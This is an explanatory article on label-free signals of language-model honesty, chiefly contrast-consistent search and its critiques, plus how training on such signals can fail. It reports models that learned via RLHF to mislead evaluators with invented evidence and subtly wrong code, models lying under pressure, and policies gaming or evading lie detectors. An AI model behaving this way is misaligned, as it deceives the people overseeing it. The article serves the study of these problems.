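# Label-free signals of model honesty and what training does to them

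## What is a label-free honesty signal, and why would anyone train on one?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get much of their behaviour from training in which developers score their answers and adjust the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores normally depend on labels, which can be a human rater's verdict, an answer key, or the result of a program that runs and checks the model's code. A label-free honesty signal is a score meant to track truth or honesty without using labels. It relies on consistency in the numbers a model computes internally, among the model's own answers, or between the answers of different models.

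The argument for label-free signals starts with a weakness of human labels, which is that raters can't always tell a right answer from a plausible wrong one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's answers, a second network called the reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the language model is then trained to produce answers with high predicted approval. Because correctness affects the reward only through the raters' judgements, a wrong answer that convinces them is rewarded as much as a right one.

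Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how RLHF affected evaluators' judgment on tasks with known answers. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten to judge a program. After RLHF they approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the output, though correctness barely rose. The evaluators' error rate went from 31.3% to 45.7% on programs. On passages, with a reward model built for that task, it went from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing between the two options. The trained models had learned, for example, to invent supporting evidence and to write partly wrong code that still passed the tests evaluators thought to try. The models were small and the evaluators had little time, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over, but the mechanism requires only that raters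 err in predictable ways.

Giving people an hour instead of three minutes would fix some of this, but it would not help on tasks that people do badly however long they take. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) tested one such task, guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote. Human annotators got 60% right. A model tuned with a label-free method got 80%, as did one tuned on the true answers. The same group then used label-free labels to build a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, and on average the result matched an assistant trained on production-grade human labels. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "supervision bottleneck" for the general problem that human labels cost more and become less informative as models approach expert level. Rewards that a program can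 verify don't fully solve the problem either, because they can still teach a model to make claims it cannot support. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies when this happens.

### Truth, belief and honesty

Honesty is different from accuracy, as shown by a Jean-Paul Sartre story that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) discusses. Pablo Ibbieta, a prisoner in the Spanish Civil War, believes that his comrade Gris is hiding with cousins. To mislead his interrogators, he tells them that Gris is in the cemetery, and Gris happens to be there. Ibbieta has lied, although his statement is true. If he had told them Gris was at the cousins' house, he would have been honest but wrong. Grading by an answer key would therefore mark his lie correct and the honest answer incorrect.

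Honesty, then, is agreement between what a model says and what it believes, whether or not the statement is true. Measuring it requires a way to find out what the model believes. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define a belief as the answer a model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it to deceive. They put a factual question to a model three times in neutral terms, with two further indirect questions where the answer is yes or no. Separately, they give it a prompt that creates a reason to lie, such as a request for a misleading press statement. They count the response as a lie if it conflicts with the model's consistent neutral answer. If the neutral answers conflict, the model has no belief on the question to contradict.

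Checking whether a model's statements match its beliefs requires no answer key, whereas measuring accuracy does, because it means comparing those beliefs with the facts. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). A test of factual knowledge is therefore a poor substitute for a test of honesty. However, their method would wrongly count a model as sincerely mistaken if it kept up a falsehood under neutral questioning. The traditional definition of lying also requires an intention to deceive, which the benchmark builds into its scenarios but does not check case by case.

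Much of the work on label-free signals aims at correctness and mentions honesty only in passing. The two goals overlap when a model knows the answer, but checking a model against itself won't reveal errors it makes sincerely and consistently.

### Where consistency comes from

One family of signals comes from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Activations carry information that may never reach the output. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), for instance, looks for a direction in the activations along which "yes" and "no" completions of the same question receive opposite, confident scores.

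Other signals come from asking a model the same question many times and measuring how much its answers agree. A majority-vote reward favors the most common answer, and semantic entropy measures how much the answers vary in meaning.

The remaining family of signals relies on agreement between models. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapts peer prediction from economics, scoring an answer by how much it helps to predict another model's answer. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026) scores a response by how likely it is under a separate model. Gorbett and Shirazi argue that using a separate model stops the model being trained from gaming the signal by agreeing with itself. Both models could still share a mistake.

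These signals depend on the assumption that consistency goes with correctness, which He and colleagues state for methods that compare a model's answers. The assumption is plausible because a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so independent errors should scatter while correct answers agree. But errors with a common cause do not scatter, so "high agreement is not always correctness" (*Self-Induced Outcome Potential*, 2026). For example, a popular misconception in the training data can produce near-perfect agreement on a false answer.

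### Probes and their errors

The usual tool for reading a model's activations is a probe, a small classifier that scores them for some property, such as truth. A common kind multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, built their lie detector this way, using activations from the model's middle layer at the last piece of the response. They fitted the weights on examples labeled for truthfulness. CCS produces a probe of much the same form without labels, so the terms for errors below apply to both, though a finding about one may not hold for the other.

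A probe gives each response a score, and the detector flags responses that score above a chosen threshold. The true positive rate is the share of deceptive responses that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of truthful responses that it flags by mistake. Lowering the threshold raises both. Cundy and Gleave's detector caught about 35% of lies at a false positive rate near zero and 99.8% at a false positive rate of 25%. AUROC summarizes performance over all thresholds as the chance that the detector scores a random deceptive response above a random truthful one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

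A detector with high scores can still perform poorly in practice. If 10 of 1,000 responses are deceptive, a detector with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1% will flag nine or ten of the deceptive responses and about ten truthful ones, so about half its alarms will be false. A high AUROC on one dataset also may not hold on another. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested a probing method, fitted with labels, that had scored 0.993 on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code on cue. It did no better than chance on misleading answers that had emerged from ordinary RLHF.

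### Measuring, selecting, rewarding

The least invasive use of a signal is to measure a finished model. The score goes into a report or sets off an alarm, and measuring does not change the model.

Selection goes further. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n responses and a scorer keeps the top one. This leaves the underlying model unchanged (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*), but it changes what users see. The standard measure of that change is the KL divergence. For each response the new procedure produces, it takes the logarithm of how many times likelier that response is than under the old procedure, then averages the results. For best-of-n, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the formula log n − (n − 1)/n. This gives about 2.5 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for the best of 32, 5.9 for the best of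 1,000, and only 10 for the best of 60,000.

Rewarding the signal in training removes that constraint. Each update starts from the model that the last update produced, so small shifts accumulate. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty, divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Under both selection and training, the score they optimised kept rising while the quality it stood for rose and then fell. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) treats the permitted divergence as a limit on "optimization pressure", which is useful for thinking about a single method but not for comparing methods. Gao and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning diverges far more than best-of-n for the same progress, and a best-of-60,000 search may well optimise a signal harder than a short training run does.

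*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) combines all these uses in one system. It fits probes to predict a stronger model's verdicts on factual claims, so its signal is labelled. The probes flag doubtful claims as a model writes, pick the best of 32 proposed corrections, and provide the reward in training. Together these uses cut false claims by 58%. Only 10 of those points came from the trained model making fewer errors unprompted. Another 35 came from placing corrections in the text as the model wrote and 13 from the corrections themselves, so most of the benefit depends on keeping the probes running.

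In reinforcement learning the model under training goes by the name of policy, a rule for producing responses. Most set-ups subtract a KL penalty from the reward:

return = reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

The reference is usually the model before this stage of training, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. A large β keeps the policy close to its old behaviour, which helps if the old behaviour was honest.

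Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) trains on the policy's own samples. It draws several responses to a prompt, scores each, subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. The update makes responses that score above the mean more likely and those below it less likely. Cundy and Gleave simulated raters who prefer a lie to the truth unless a detector flags the lie, with rewards of 2 for a missed lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a caught lie. If a group contains one missed lie, two truthful answers and one caught lie, the mean reward is 0.75 and the normalised scores are about 1.15, 0.23, 0.23 and −1.61. The update then pushes the missed lie up five times as hard as either truthful answer. If every response in a group earns the same score, the group contributes nothing to the update, however many of the responses are wrong, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards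 for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out. A majority-vote reward therefore can't move a model away from a wrong answer that it gives in every response.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on a fixed list of response pairs, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. It widens the gap between their probabilities relative to the gap in the reference model. The policy generates no responses during training, so it cannot be rewarded for discovering a new kind of evasion. However, Lambert notes that DPO often lowers the probability of both responses, the rejected one by more, and that this may raise the probability of behaviour that appears in neither response and that nobody scored.

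### Three ways to fail

Suppose a father judges whether his daughter is lying by whether she blushes. This can mislead him in three ways, each with a different remedy. She may be shy and blush whenever anyone questions her, in which case blushing never measured her honesty. Blushing may have measured it once, but the signal has drifted because she now takes a medicine that keeps her face pale. Or she may have noticed what he looks for and started wearing make-up to hide her blushes, which is gaming.

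A label-free signal can measure something other than honesty even before anyone trains on it. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested label-free methods on classifying political statements as true or false. Most of the methods were better at classifying the statements by political leaning, which was the more prominent feature in the model's activations. Training on such a score would optimise the wrong property from the start.

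Training on anything can cause drift. The probe's weights stay fixed while the model's activations change, so the probe becomes less accurate even though nothing rewarded the model for fooling it. Prasad and colleagues avoid drift during training by having a frozen copy of the original model read the new policy's text and running the probes on the copy's activations. Cundy and Gleave likewise report detector results from the original model. In both cases, only a change in the text can change the score.

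A trained model games a signal if it satisfies the signal without becoming more honest or accurate. The best possible policy under Cundy and Gleave's rewards is to lie undetected, but whether training produces this policy is an open question. A model may game a label-free signal without doing anything that resembles lying. Wen, Ankner and colleagues scored sets of true/false labels partly by how well a model could predict each label from the rest. They saw that giving every item the same label would inflate this score, so they added logical constraints to rule it out. Similarly, a policy that answered "7" to every arithmetic question would get a perfect majority-vote reward.

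An experiment needs two checks to separate these failures. The first is to test the signal against known answers on the model before training, which shows whether it measured honesty to begin with. The second is to train another copy of the model for as long on a reward that ignores the signal, which shows how much accuracy the signal loses to drift alone. Without that second copy, a fall in a probe's AUROC after training could equally be due to drift or gaming.

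## How does contrast-consistent search work, and does it find knowledge?

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is a good candidate for the first of those checks, because several groups have compared its results with known answers on models that nobody had trained against it. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced CCS as a way to find out what a model knows even when its output is false. They argued that models probably keep some internal record of what is true, since truth is useful for many tasks. Such a record can't mark both a clear-cut statement and its negation as true. They expected few other features of the activations to have this structure, so they searched for a direction that does. If CCS does find what the model takes to be true, comparing its results with the model's output would reveal dishonesty without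 an answer key.

### From a question to a score

CCS starts from a list of yes/no questions and turns each into a contrast pair, the same question completed once with "yes" and once with "no". For example, "Are cats mammals? Yes" (written x+) and "Are cats mammals? No" (written x−) form one pair. One of the two texts is true, but CCS does not need labels showing which. It runs the language model on both texts and records its activations at the last token, the final word or word fragment of each text. CCS does not change the model.

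The activations within a pair should differ because one text ends in "yes" and the other in "no", and because one is true and the other false. Only the second difference is of interest, so Burns and colleagues remove the first. They average the activations of all the "yes" texts and subtract that average from each of them, then do the same for the "no" texts. After this normalisation both groups have the same average, so a direction that merely separates "yes" from "no" no longer stands out.

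Normalisation works as intended only if about half the right answers are "yes". Suppose a direction gives +1 for a true text and −1 for a false one, and 90% of the right answers are "yes". The "yes" texts then average 0.8 and the "no" texts −0.8. Subtracting these averages leaves most pairs at 0.2 and −0.2, a fifth of their original separation. If every right answer were "yes", the separation would vanish. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* found that performance on two of the original datasets dropped considerably once the split reached 20/80 for film reviews and 10/90 for a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Burns and colleagues had balanced their datasets, which requires the labels that CCS is supposed to do without. Nobody could balance the answers to a question such as "Is this plan catastrophic to humanity?", because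 the right answer should almost always be "no".

The next step fits a linear probe, the weighted-sum kind described earlier, whose score between 0 and 1 stands for the probability that the text is true. Since there are no labels, the weights have to come from somewhere else. CCS chooses them to minimise the sum of two losses, averaged over all the pairs:

consistency loss = [p(x+) − (1 − p(x−))]²

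confidence loss = min{p(x+), p(x−)}²

The consistency loss is zero when the two scores add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The confidence loss is zero when the lower of the two scores is zero. If the probe gives the "yes" text 0.9 and the "no" text 0.2, the consistency loss is (0.9 − (1 − 0.2))² = 0.01, the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, and the total is 0.05.

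Minimising the sum of the two losses rules out the trivial solution that each has on its own. A probe that always output 0.5 would have a consistency loss of 0 but a confidence loss of 0.25 on every pair. A probe that always output 0 would have a confidence loss of 0 but a consistency loss of 1 on every pair.

CCS answers a question by averaging two estimates of the probability that the answer is "yes": the score of the "yes" text, and one minus the score of the "no" text. In the example these are 0.9 and 0.8, which gives a prediction of 0.85. The probe that CCS finds depends on the random starting weights, so Burns and colleagues ran the search ten times and kept the probe with the lowest loss.

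At best, a score of 0.85 shows which side of a question the model favors, not its degree of belief. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) point out in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that the confidence loss pushes scores to the extremes however uncertain the model is. The loss is 0.16 for scores of 0.6 and 0.4, but almost zero for 0.99 and 0.01.

### Which group of answers is "yes"?

Neither loss depends on which answer is true. If one probe scores a pair 0.9 and 0.1, a second probe with the sign of every weight reversed scores it 0.1 and 0.9. The two probes have the same loss but give opposite answers. CCS therefore sorts questions into two groups without determining which group should get the answer "yes".

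Burns and colleagues tested both assignments against the answer key and reported the higher accuracy, so no CCS probe could score below 50%. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for methods that detect false model output, likewise uses its training labels to decide whether a high CCS score means true or false output.

Burns and colleagues also described a way, in principle, to identify which group is true without labels. If the probe's two groups correspond to true and false, then joining a statement from each group with "and" produces a false statement, so whichever group the joined statement falls into is the false one. This assumes that the model represents joined statements correctly and that the probe has found truth. The test can't confirm the second assumption, because a probe that tracked the opinions of some logically consistent person would also pass.

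The ambiguity matters little in practice because a few questions with known answers would resolve it. It is harder to tell whether the two groups have anything to do with truth.

### The first results

Burns and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets, which covered sentiment, topics, reading comprehension, common sense, story endings and inference between sentences. They left T0 out of the averages because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. Across the other five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly, with the threshold adjusted so that half the answers came out each way, gave 67.2%. A probe trained with labels on the same activations reached 83.7%. CCS's margin over guessing was a little over 60% of that probe's margin.

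The accuracy of CCS varied a good deal between models. It reached 82.1% on UnifiedQA, a model tuned to answer questions, but only 61.7% on GPT-J, the only model tested with the same basic design as later chatbots. CCS was less sensitive to the wording of the prompt than direct questioning was.

In the experiment most relevant to honesty, Burns and colleagues placed a series of absurdly wrong answers before each question, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon, hoping the model would imitate them. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy when asked directly fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. An introduction with correct answers had a similar effect, so the text may have confused the model rather than led it to give answers it knew were wrong. The robustness of CCS also depended on where it read the activations. When it read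 them from the part of the network that produces the output, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, a drop similar to that in the model's direct answers.

Two further results suggested that the probes had found something general. A probe fitted on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, slightly more than probes fitted on each dataset separately. CCS also classified the Amazon reviews with 93.7% accuracy on a version of the model DeBERTa whose output was nearly useless in the chosen format. The output's accuracy was 71.6%, so the activations evidently held information that the output did not convey.

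Burns and colleagues did not test the method on models that were lying, because they lacked a suitable setup. They also noted that the method can work only if the model can judge whether the text is true and does so while reading it.

### Any feature can satisfy the losses

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the two CCS losses do not pick out knowledge. Their first theorem shows that for any yes/no feature of the questions, meaning any rule that assigns each question a 0 or a 1, there is a probe that has the lowest possible loss and whose predictions match that feature exactly. This undermines the case for CCS, which rested on the claim that few features other than knowledge have the right logical structure.

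Suppose a probe gives the "yes" text 1 and the "no" text 0 whenever the question mentions an animal, and the reverse whenever it does not. The two scores add up to 1, so the consistency loss is zero, and one of them is 0, so the confidence loss is zero too. Both losses are built from squares and cannot be negative, so no probe can do better. The averaged prediction is 1 for every question that mentions an animal and 0 for every other question, so "Are cats mammals?" and "Are cats reptiles?" would both get the answer "yes". The same construction works for any other feature.

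The second theorem covers probes with intermediate scores, like the ones that training produces. By this theorem, any probe can be converted into another that reports any chosen feature and has the same loss. The conversion keeps the scores on questions where the original prediction already matches the feature, and replaces each score p with 1 − p on the rest.

For this theorem, Farquhar and colleagues first corrected the confidence loss, which rewards scores near 0 but not scores near 1. Their version is the square of the smallest distance from either score to 0 or 1. With scores of 0.9 and 0.2, the confidence loss and the consistency loss are both 0.01. Subtracting each score from 1 gives 0.1 and 0.8, which leaves both losses unchanged but moves the prediction from 0.85 to 0.15.

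These results remove a reason for trusting CCS, because a low loss is no evidence that a probe has found truth. They don't show that CCS fails, because they prove only that the unwanted probes exist as mathematical rules, not that a linear probe can express them or that the search would find one. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome depends on the prompt, the model and the optimisation procedure.

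The restriction to linear probes does exclude some features. Suppose the activations stored the final "yes" or "no" and the presence of an animal as two separate quantities added together. Normalisation would remove the first, and both halves of a pair would then receive the same score, so the scores could not be confidently opposite. A linear probe can report the animal feature only if the model also represents some combination of the feature and the answer, such as whether the two match. Truth is a combination of this kind, since a text is true when its answer matches the right one. Finding out how many other combinations a model represents, and how prominently, requires experiments.

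### Distracting the probe

Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments on three models: Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters; T5-11B, which the original study also used; and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B tuned to follow instructions. In each setting, they fitted 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random starting weights. For comparison, they applied two standard techniques to the differences between the paired activations. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the differences vary most, and k-means divides them into two clusters.

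In the first experiment, the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. All the label-free methods did well on ordinary prompts to Chinchilla. Farquhar and colleagues then added a random word, "Banana" or "Shed", to the end of each prompt, using the same word for both halves of a pair. Accuracy on the reviews dropped to 50%. PCA and k-means sorted the prompts mainly by the added word, and a substantial number of the CCS probes identified that word with 100% accuracy. Sentiment still divided the activations, but less prominently than the added word did.

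On a topic-classification task, by contrast, the right answer remained the most prominent feature of Chinchilla's activations even with the random words present. PCA and k-means still found it, while CCS sometimes found the topic and sometimes the word. T5-FLAN-XXL was also more resistant to the random words. On T5-11B, every label-free method failed the topic task with or without the random words, although a probe trained with labels could solve it. Activations can therefore contain information that is not prominent enough for label-free methods to find.

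The second experiment replaced the random word with an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews whom everyone copies, and said that she thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. For Chinchilla and T5-11B, stating her opinion once was enough to make the probes predict it instead of the review's sentiment. For T5-FLAN-XXL, the effect was clear only after the prompt stated her opinion about five times, and even then some CCS probes still predicted the review's sentiment.

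Alice's opinion was implicit in the third experiment. The prompt gave worked examples in which she identified the topic of a text correctly, except when the text was about a company. In those cases she gave the wrong answer because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla predicted the answer Alice would give, though they performed well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly predicted the correct topic, and T5-FLAN-XXL did not show the effect.

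The experiments with Alice are harder to interpret than the one with random words. The company prompts end with "Alice says" followed by a choice, so the completed text can be read as a claim about Alice, which is true if it reports her answer correctly, even when she gives the wrong topic. The film prompts explain that everybody copies Alice and then ask "What do you think?", so a probe that follows her opinion might be tracking what the speaker would think. Farquhar and colleagues also mention that the probe might be detecting whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the word at the end. The random words avoid the first two problems because they have no bearing on the review under any reading, and they are the clearest evidence that this type of search can settle on an irrelevant feature.

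A fourth experiment, with no added distraction, used three prompts that a researcher could plausibly choose for TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. On Chinchilla, the plain prompt gave poor accuracy. Adding instructions to take each question literally and avoid common myths improved it, especially for PCA and k-means, whether or not the prompt attributed the answers to a "Professor Smith". Differences between prompts were less systematic on the other two models.

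Farquhar and colleagues argue that a detector of knowledge should not depend on such details. A defender of CCS could answer that the instructions cause the model to evaluate the truth of the text, which Burns and colleagues had named as a condition for success. That answer is reasonable, but the user still has no label-free way to choose the prompt. One prompt may bring out the model's view and another the popular misconception, and the loss does not distinguish the two.

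Stricter consistency rules might exclude random words, but Farquhar and colleagues doubt that they would exclude other people's beliefs. A model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing what various political groups, cultures and famous individuals believe. If those beliefs are coherent, they satisfy the same rules of logic as the model's own knowledge. According to Farquhar and colleagues, Burns argues that only a few features would pass, so researchers could list them and identify the one that represents the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect the list to be long. Neither side had counted these features, and the two experiments with Alice show at most that a model can build a feature for a character's beliefs when a prompt describes that character.

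### How much does the consistency loss matter?

Burns and colleagues had themselves tried simpler methods on the same contrast pairs. Their PCA variant subtracts the normalised activations of each "no" text from those of the matching "yes" text. It then finds the direction along which these differences vary most, and classifies each question by whether its difference is positive or negative along that direction. This variant averaged 70.1% accuracy, against 71.2% for CCS. Another variant, which looks for a direction where the differences form two clusters, averaged 70.2%.

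Emmons (2023), in *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search*, concluded that the method's performance comes mostly from the contrast pairs. When the two texts in a pair are nearly identical except for their truth, truth is likely to be the largest difference between them, and standard techniques can find it. Emmons compares this with older work that found a direction for gender in word representations by applying PCA to ten differences such as "she" minus "he". In both cases, the choice of pairs largely determines what the method finds.

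Emmons also showed why PCA does so well without any explicit rule about consistency. Let X be the position of a "yes" text along some direction and Y the position of the matching "no" text. Normalisation makes the average of each zero, and the variance of the differences is then

Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

where E stands for the average over all pairs. The first two terms are large when positions are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the total when X and Y have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. PCA therefore favours directions with much the same properties as CCS.

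In their last experiment, Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and PCA gave the same answer more often than two independent methods with the same accuracies would. Two independent methods that are each right 80% of the time agree on 68% of questions, because both are right on 64% and both are wrong on 4%. Farquhar and colleagues took the higher agreement as support for Emmons and as a sign that the consistency rule contributes little. But any two methods that track truth would agree more often than independent ones if some questions are harder for the model than others. And by Emmons's algebra, PCA does take consistency into account, contrary to what Farquhar and colleagues suppose. The comparison of accuracies is better evidence for the role of the contrast pairs.

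In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) removed each loss in turn to see what it contributed. They used Llama-2-7b, a newer chatbot-type model, and read the activations at the answer word. The table gives the average accuracy over 30 random starts on the datasets where CCS did best.

| Dataset | Both losses | Confidence loss only | Consistency loss only |
|---|---|---|---|
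| Comparisons | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| Spanish–English translations | 99% | 96% | 64% |
| Locations of cities | 99% | 98% | 70% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 94% | 67% |
| Film reviews | 87% | 81% | 60% |

Dropping the consistency loss, supposedly the central part of the method, did little harm, while dropping the confidence loss did a lot. Schouten and Bloem's explanation is that a direction along which the activations hardly vary satisfies the consistency loss whatever the texts mean, because both scores stay close to 0.5 and so add up to about 1. The confidence loss steers the search towards directions with more variation. This usually helps because contrast pairs tend to make truth one of those directions, but the confidence loss would equally favour any other feature that varied more.

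Their results also limit Emmons's conclusion. When they read the activations at the full stop after the answer instead of at the answer itself, the PCA variant fell to between 51% and 56% on three datasets where CCS still scored over 90%. PCA had probably picked a direction along which the activations varied widely overall but the two halves of a pair showed little opposition. So the choice between CCS and PCA can matter a great deal, though it made little difference to the averages in the original study.

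Schouten and Bloem also found a distracting feature that nobody had planted. In COPA, a test of everyday cause and effect, the average CCS probe was right only 59% of the time. They rewrote the search so that it ranks directions by how strongly the paired texts oppose each other along them. Two directions stood out for COPA. The first tracked whether the answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. For example, the candidate results of a host serving dinner were that the guests were gracious and that they went hungry. The second direction predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy. Such a list can show a user, without labels, that the pairs differ in more than one respect, but it can't show which of the directions is truth.

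### Negation and belief

Levinstein and Herrmann tested CCS on simpler contrast pairs, each a statement and its negation, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". With the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA, they got very low losses but accuracies between 50% and 57%. In the layer with the lowest loss, the probe's average score was 0.990 for statements without a negation and 0.012 for negated statements. The probe had learned to detect the word "not", which is the kind of difference that normalisation should remove.

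The detailed figures come from probes with a hidden layer of 100 units, which are more flexible than the linear probes Burns and colleagues mainly used. Normalisation gives both groups the same average, so a linear probe's average score before the final conversion to a probability would also be the same for both. A linear probe could hardly have separated them so completely. The extra flexibility probably explains how these probes separated the groups despite the normalisation, but it may not explain the whole failure, because Levinstein and Herrmann report that accuracy stayed low across the variety of methods they tried.

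Probes that Levinstein and Herrmann trained with labels had as much trouble with negation as CCS did. Probes trained on statements about animals, cities and other subjects classified scientific facts with 81–83% accuracy. On negated versions of such facts, their accuracy was only 37–41%, which is worse than guessing and suggests that they often classified a statement and its negation the same way. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised this to 53–60%. Even with labels, the probes had learned something that merely correlated with truth in the training examples. CCS's failure on negations is therefore a weak argument for going back to labels.

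Levinstein and Herrmann's theoretical objection resembles the first theorem of Farquhar and colleagues, which came some months later. The probability that a statement is true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is false or not commonly believed, equals 1, and the same holds if another property replaces "commonly believed". Consistency therefore cannot separate truth from such mixtures. Their simpler example, "most people believe it", is more worrying in practice. On a question where most people hold a view, the probe could judge both statements in the pair by whether most people believe them and still be consistent. It would also agree with the answer key on every question that people generally get right, so an ordinary accuracy test would not expose it.

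Even an accurate probe might not reveal what a model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and then reversing his advice. The forecasts are accurate, but they are not the forecaster's beliefs, since he buys shares according to his own view. Similarly, a probe could extract correct answers from activations that the model uses in some other way or doesn't use at all.

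They therefore adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for when a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use the pattern in doing its task, and it must be possible for the pattern to be wrong. A CCS probe's accuracy is evidence only about the first condition. To test the second, a researcher would have to change the activations along the probe's direction and see whether the model's behaviour changed accordingly.

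If a probe reads information that the model does not use, a conflict between the probe and the model's output is not a lie. The MASK benchmark avoids this problem by defining belief behaviourally, but that definition misses beliefs the model never expresses, and finding those was the reason for probing the model's internals.

Levinstein and Herrmann regard whether language models have beliefs as an open empirical question. They argue that tracking truth may be a good way to predict words, in reply to critics who say that a system trained only to predict the next word has no concern with truth. In a follow-up, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), they set out conditions that an internal representation would have to meet to count as a belief, while allowing that current models may contain nothing that meets them.

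### When truth is the prominent feature

The experiments that undermine CCS also provide the best evidence for it. When the prompts included neither the random words nor Alice, the label-free methods classified film reviews well on Chinchilla. Schouten and Bloem's probes were right at least 99% of the time on comparisons, translations and the locations of cities. A method that picks up the most prominent difference between two texts will find truth when truth is that difference, and choosing the contrast pairs carefully often ensures that it is. The theorems don't count against this, because they don't cover which features a model represents prominently.

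The idea also extends beyond yes/no questions. In *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models*, Stoehr, Cheng and colleagues (2023) adapted it to tasks such as ordering countries by size, where every comparison of two items supplies a contrast pair. Their probes outperformed prompting on two small models and did at least as well as prompting a much larger model. On average, a version that compared three items at a time did best.

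Tuning a model to follow instructions seemed to help, since T5-FLAN-XXL resisted the distractions better than T5-11B did. Developers tune nearly all chatbots this way, but this is only one pair of models, and results on harder tasks have been less encouraging. In the study of label-free elicitation described earlier, Wen and colleagues also ran CCS, using the labels to choose the best layer and the better of the two assignments of "true" and "false". It scored 67% on school mathematics, 63% on TruthfulQA and 53% on comparing responses from an assistant. The last figure is close to guessing, even with help from the labels. Schouten and Bloem's probes averaged a similar 54% on the inference dataset RTE.

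CCS therefore does best on questions whose answers people can readily check, although it is meant to replace human labels where people can't. Accuracy on city locations would be a good reason to trust a probe on river locations, but a much weaker reason to trust it on whether a model is concealing a flaw in its own code. In the code case, the most prominent difference might be what a reviewer would believe, and the loss would not show that the probe had found this instead of the truth. Researchers have tried to fix this by removing distracting features before the search, as in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024). The 2026 stress tests by Canavan and colleagues examine how well newer methods work when truth is not the most prominent feature.

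## Do newer unsupervised methods avoid the problem?

Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS tends to settle on the most prominent feature, whether or not that feature is truth. Two newer methods are meant to avoid this. Cluster normalisation removes distracting features from the activations before a probe is fitted. Internal coherence maximisation (ICM) uses no probe and instead searches for a set of labels that the model can easily predict from one another. Both beat CCS on the tests their inventors chose, and ICM came close to matching training on true labels. Results are much worse on data where something other than truth is prominent.

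### Removing the distraction

A random word, like the animal feature discussed earlier, can mislead a linear probe only if the model also represents some combination of the word and the answer. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* shows how such a combination remains after CCS's normalisation.

Suppose that, along some direction, "yes" texts are at +1 and "no" texts at −1 when the prompt ends in "Banana", and the other way round when it ends in "Shed". If the two words are equally common, the "yes" texts average zero over the whole dataset, and so do the "no" texts. The normalisation in CCS subtracts these averages, so it changes nothing. The two texts in each pair are still well away from zero on opposite sides, so a probe that uses this direction has a low loss and sorts the prompts by their last word.

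Cluster normalisation divides the prompts into groups and normalises each group separately. In the "Banana" group the "yes" texts average +1, so subtracting the average moves them to zero and removes the distraction. The method forms the groups without labels by averaging the two activations in each pair and clustering the averages. One half of each pair is true and the other false, so truth should cancel out of the average and not influence the groups. Laurito and colleagues say that this seems to hold in practice but may need more study. The balance between "yes" and "no" answers that CCS needs must now hold within every group.

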